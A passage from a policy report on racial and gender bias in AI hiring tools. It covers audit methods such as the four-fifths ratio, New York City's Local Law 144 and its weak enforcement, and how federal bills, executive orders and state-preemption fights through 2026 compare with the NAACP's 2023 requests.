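An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned characteristics. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores than white men. The researchers estimated that these gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

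Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found racial bias in the opposite direction. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, its culture and a demand for selectivity, models that had seemed fair in simpler tests favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the gaps. Suppressing information about race and sex in the models' internal processing usually reduced the gaps to below 1%.

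The direction of the bias can depend on the model and on what the employer types into it. These results therefore support neither a blanket claim that language models discriminate against Black applicants nor one that they are fair, but they favor Givens's proposal to test systems where customers use them. Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

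Human recruiters are not neutral either. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. An employer that replaced biased recruiters with a slightly less biased model would reduce discrimination, but if many employers bought the same model, it could reject the same people at all of them. The most useful evidence would come from experiments inside the systems employers use that followed candidates through to interviews and job offers.

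### What a bias audit measures

Auditors of hiring tools usually compare selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6. A ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, is a common warning sign, so this tool would need a closer look. Selecting 40 Black applicants would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

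The warning line comes from guidelines that the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The federal personnel office removed them from its own regulations on July 31, 2026, but this had limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw them, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The guidelines also tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is still relevant to the job, according to the National Law Review. An auditor can calculate the ratio without the guidelines, but employers would lose a shared federal standard for deciding how to respond to a low result.

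A ratio of 0.6 does not show why the gap exists. The tool may penalize something associated with race, or the applicants may differ in relevant experience. With few applicants, the gap could also easily arise by chance, as when a tool selects 3 of 10 Black applicants and 5 of 10 white applicants.

A good ratio can also hide problems. A tool could select both groups at the same rate while choosing the strongest white applicants and a random set of Black ones. The calculation also leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because an algorithm did not show them the advertisement. If a tool selected 50% of white men and 47% of equally qualified Black men, its ratio would be 0.94, and it would comfortably pass despite a gap at the top of the range An and colleagues estimated. Name-swapping experiments can detect such a gap because they hold qualifications constant, so an audit combining both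 methods would reveal more than either alone.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make such audits routine. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Auditors compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law does not require them to examine age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio between groups' results, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer might be sued for discrimination under other laws.

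In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot tell which employers broke the law, because it largely leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered.

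In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) found that the city agency responsible had done little to check compliance. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two from July 2023 to June 2025. When state auditors called the city's help line with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

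The NAACP later demanded audits by government entities, which would depend on agencies doing better than this. New York's experience is good evidence that an audit law achieves little when employers decide whether it covers them and the regulator waits for complaints. It is much weaker evidence about whether audits reduce bias, because so few employers published one. To find out, a regulator would need a list of every employer using these tools, with each employer's selection rates before and after its first audit. It could then compare the changes with those at similar employers that did not have to conduct an audit.

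## What became of Johnson's requests in federal policy

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring the bias audits, representative data or federal standards that Johnson asked for. Several federal documents and bills resemble his requests, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them because many other people wanted the same things. The White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", published a year before the forum, had already called for representative data and independent evaluation. A lawmaker or an official document crediting Johnson or the NAACP would be stronger evidence.

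The main documents do not credit Johnson or the NAACP with influencing federal policy. In the Senate AI roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed Johnson among the guests but named neither him nor the NAACP in its recommendations. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts mentioned neither when he promoted his AI Civil Rights Act in a floor speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Markey, 2024). Senate staff may have used Johnson's statement without citing it, but these documents do not show that they did.

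### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, six days after the forum, so the discussion had almost no time to shape it. The order required the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights laws against discrimination by automated systems, and to report on AI in criminal justice, including policing and sentencing. The housing department had to explain how fair housing law applies to tenant-screening software and online advertising. The Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.

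These instructions came close to Johnson's request for federal standards with safeguards against racial bias, but they did not make private companies audit their systems. Johnson attended the signing. In an NAACP statement released that day, he praised the order but called it "just the beginning" and said its safeguards must apply to voting rights in particular. The NAACP mentioned his appearance at the forum without claiming it had influenced the order.

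Federal agencies also explained how existing law applied to AI. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), they warned that unrepresentative data, opaque models and poor design could lead to unlawful discrimination. Johnson had raised the first two problems, but four of the agencies had already issued a similar statement in April 2023, six months before the forum.

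President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order that called for AI free of ideological bias. Johnson had used "bias" to mean unequal treatment by race, whereas the new administration was mainly concerned with political slant in AI output.

### The Senate AI roadmap

The forums' hosts published their roadmap in May 2024. It was specific about research funding and much vaguer about discrimination. The hosts acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" but didn't say whether they agreed. They encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively."

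Other passages were closer to Johnson's requests. The senators wanted civil rights law to apply consistently to AI, and they wanted regulators to have the information they needed to enforce it. If necessary, Congress could require transparency, testing and evaluation for high-risk uses, case by case. The senators also supported legislation to ensure that financial companies use "accurate and representative data", and suggested promoting such data in health care. Johnson had asked for representative data in AI generally.

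The senators listed "commercial AI auditing standards" among the testing methods that committees could support, but did not propose making audits mandatory or comparing results by race. They wanted committees to consider a consistent approach to public transparency, as long as the rules did "not inhibit innovation."

The senators encouraged AI companies to label AI-generated election content and to protect voters from "objectively false" material while respecting free speech. Johnson also wanted to protect free speech, but he thought platforms should be held accountable for spreading falsehoods, whereas the senators relied mainly on companies to act voluntarily. The roadmap came closer to his request for technology literacy by proposing a public awareness campaign similar to those for digital literacy.

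Civil rights groups were disappointed. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference said the senators had focused "almost solely" on investment that would benefit large technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). The digital rights group Access Now complained in *AI Action Summit* that the word "bias" appeared only three times in the road map, twice in the appendix. The senators also discussed disparate impact and antidiscrimination law, so the count understates their attention to bias, but it is consistent with the lack of detailed proposals.

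In *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil Rights*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law criticized the roadmap for not addressing AI in policing, criminal justice or immigration enforcement. Johnson had devoted a third of his statement to criminal justice. The senators suggested that federal law enforcement agencies use more data analytics against drug trafficking, but proposed no safeguards against racial bias in that work.

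Schumer called the roadmap "balanced" and said the hosts had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the work of Senate committees, Roll Call reported. That aim explains why the roadmap contains no draft law on bias, but not why the hosts endorsed a spending target of $32 billion a year without also endorsing a requirement to test hiring or lending software for discrimination.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

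Markey's bill is the closest match to what Johnson wanted. Markey introduced it in September 2024, but it did not get out of committee before that Congress ended. He and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it on December 2, 2025. The Senate version, S. 3308, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, had five sponsors, all Democrats, and went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted the government to enforce existing laws instead.

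According to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill*, the bill would ban algorithmic discrimination based on traits such as race, sex and disability in important decisions, including those about jobs, education, housing, health care and finance. Developers would have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harm, including assessing a system before its release, commissioning independent audits, advertising the product accurately and consulting communities it may affect.

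According to the racial justice group Color Of Change, companies would have to test their AI for racial bias, fix the problems they find and prove compliance through independent audits. This would provide the third-party verification Johnson asked for, although its value would depend on who chose the auditors and what counted as a failure. The NAACP's 2024 resolution had gone further by calling for government audits.

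The bill would also let people choose whether a human or an algorithm makes the final decision. A job applicant who distrusted screening software could ask for a person to review the application. This would help someone the software had misjudged, but it would not guarantee a fair result, because human recruiters also discriminate. If many applicants chose a human, employers would lose much of the time the software saves them.

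The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's oversight provisions. That arrangement looks weaker than in 2024, because the commission now treats some safeguards against bias as possible consumer deception. Its current leaders might be reluctant to enforce a law requiring companies to correct bias. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) says the bill would also establish legal protections for people harmed by AI tools, which would matter more if the commission did little to enforce the bill.

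The NAACP supports the bill. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Rep. Jayapal's office, includes the NAACP in its full list of endorsers of the 2025 version. *Senator Markey’s AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from Sen. Markey's office, has no statement from the NAACP. In his 2024 speech, Markey counted 80 endorsers of the earlier version but did not name them, so it is unclear from the speech whether the NAACP was among them.

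The NAACP endorsed the finished bill, but the Lawyers' Committee is more likely to have influenced its text. In December 2023 the committee published a model law, the Online Civil Rights Act, which would ban algorithmic discrimination and require testing before and after companies put a system into use. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, said it worked "in partnership" with the sponsors on the 2025 bill. Alondra Nelson and the AFL-CIO also endorsed the bill. Nelson attended the same forum as Johnson, as did the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

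### The fight over state laws

Johnson asked for federal rules in 2023, but by the end of 2025 he was defending state ones. Republicans in Congress had tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in that year's tax and spending bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Members of Congress cited the vote in a letter opposing a new attempt to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The vote shows how unpopular the moratorium was, but it is weak evidence of support for rules against racial bias, because senators could oppose the moratorium to protect children online or to preserve their states' powers.

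In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI regulation by executive order. He told federal agencies to challenge state laws, allowed them to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration opposed, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules. In *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP and seven other groups jointly argued that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, and that the administration was trying to manufacture conflicts between state and federal law.

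Johnson objected that Trump's order restricted the states without creating enforceable federal standards on civil rights, environmental justice or accountability. "Federal leadership should raise the floor for civil rights and equity," he said. This helps explain why the NAACP could endorse the 2022 privacy bill even though it preempted state laws. That bill offered federal protections in return, whereas the order offered none. But a floor would let states pass stronger protections than Congress's, which the privacy bill mostly did not allow.

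The NAACP (2025) issued a second statement with the Climate Justice Alliance, an environmental coalition. The statement was mainly about data centers, and the two groups warned that the order would lead to more construction in already polluted neighborhoods. They called on state attorneys general to defend states' right to regulate AI. For the NAACP, preemption therefore threatened both its older campaign against biased algorithms and its newer one against pollution.

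### Federal bills in 2026

The main House proposal of 2026 would affect some of Johnson's requests differently from others because it treats the development of AI separately from its use. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also spare laws that apply to everyone, not just AI companies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

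New York City's audit law would probably survive, since it covers employers that use hiring tools, and so would ordinary state laws against discrimination. But a state could not require developers to train AI on representative data, Johnson's first request. Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Auditors and researchers could still test a finished system for bias, but they would have less information about its source.

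The draft's own safety rules apply to large developers and concern catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A lending model could treat thousands of Black applicants unfairly without meeting that definition. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference called the omission of civil rights "unacceptable" in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also urged Congress to oppose any preemption of state AI laws.

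In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care could help people harmed by biased systems, but only if Congress defined it to cover discrimination.

The Senate Commerce Committee advanced an AI bill by Markey in August, but it concerned children. The bill would limit manipulative chatbot design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. The committee removed individuals' right to sue from the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

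The Leadership Conference and seven other organizations, not including the NAACP, complained that the bills the committee considered that day had no protections against discrimination. *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (The Leadership Conference, 2026) cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported requiring companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The Leadership Conference commissioned the poll. Support for this principle does not settle what test companies should have to pass.

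A provision in the Clarity Act, a bill on digital assets, could weaken existing protections by authorizing test projects for AI in financial services. Common Cause and eight other groups (2026) warned that participating companies could get sweeping exemptions from fair lending and housing laws. The Legal Defense Fund signed their letter, but the NAACP did not. The projects could help companies and regulators learn how new tools work, but real applicants could lose protection against unfair decisions about their loans or homes.

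### The status of each request

Johnson's request for technology literacy has had the most direct federal response. In April 2025 Trump signed an order promoting AI education in schools, but it focuses on preparing students to understand and use AI, whereas Johnson wanted people to be able to recognize false information.

| Johnson's request | Nearest federal action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
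| Representative training data | Roadmap proposals for finance and health care | No general requirement |
| Transparency | Roadmap proposal for public disclosure rules | No general requirement |
| Accountability for harm | AI Civil Rights Act | Not law |
| Testing and third-party audits | AI Civil Rights Act | Not law |
| Diverse development teams | No close match | No requirement |
| Federal standards against racial bias | Biden's 2023 order | Revoked in January 2025 |
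| Platforms answering for falsehoods | Roadmap proposals on AI-generated election content | Mostly voluntary |
| Technology literacy | Trump's 2025 order on AI education | Active, but with a different aim |
| A say for affected communities | Consultation under the AI Civil Rights Act | Not law |

### The next Congress

Skinner and Feldman (2026) reported in *Democrats Lay Out Priorities for New Congress After Midterm Wins* that Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the AI Civil Rights Act, the bill will expire in January, and Markey and Clarke would have to introduce it a third time. Schumer, who invited Johnson to the 2023 forum, will again lead the Senate majority.

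On December 1, the NAACP and seven other civil rights groups sent Schumer and the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, a joint agenda that includes AI. Henderson (2026), in *Civil Rights Agenda*, reports that the groups want comprehensive regulation of algorithmic bias in housing, jobs, loans, prices and health care. They also ask for independent audits and for people harmed by biased systems to have the right to sue. Johnson's 2023 statement had called for accountability without explaining how an injured person could get it.

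The groups also want rules on where companies build data centers, with local communities keeping their authority over the facilities. Johnson had asked for affected communities to have a say in AI generally. In Henderson's account, the new agenda would not give communities comparable authority over the algorithms used to judge them. The groups did ask for quarterly meetings between congressional leaders and national civil rights organizations, which could give those organizations more regular access than a single forum.

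AI is unlikely to be the new Congress's first priority. The civil rights groups put it in the final sections of their agenda and began with voting rights, which Associated Press' *A civil rights coalition asks the new Congress to prioritize its causes* (2026) also emphasized. House Democratic leaders plan to start with health care and the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026).

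Civil rights groups have already given House Democrats more detailed proposals. In The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), 30 organizations asked the party's AI commission to support mandatory bias testing and to write disparate impact liability for AI into law. That liability would then survive even if the administration succeeded in weakening the existing rules. The NAACP did not sign the letter, although it had praised the same legal test in its 2024 resolution on broadband.

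Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass. He has already attacked Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, so he would probably oppose a national version. Democratic committee chairs could hold hearings on biased AI and question the agencies that have stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. Democratic leaders could also keep a preemption bill from reaching a vote, and they would not need Trump's signature to do so. But Trahan and two other Democrats helped release the House draft, so the leaders would first have to persuade some of their own members.
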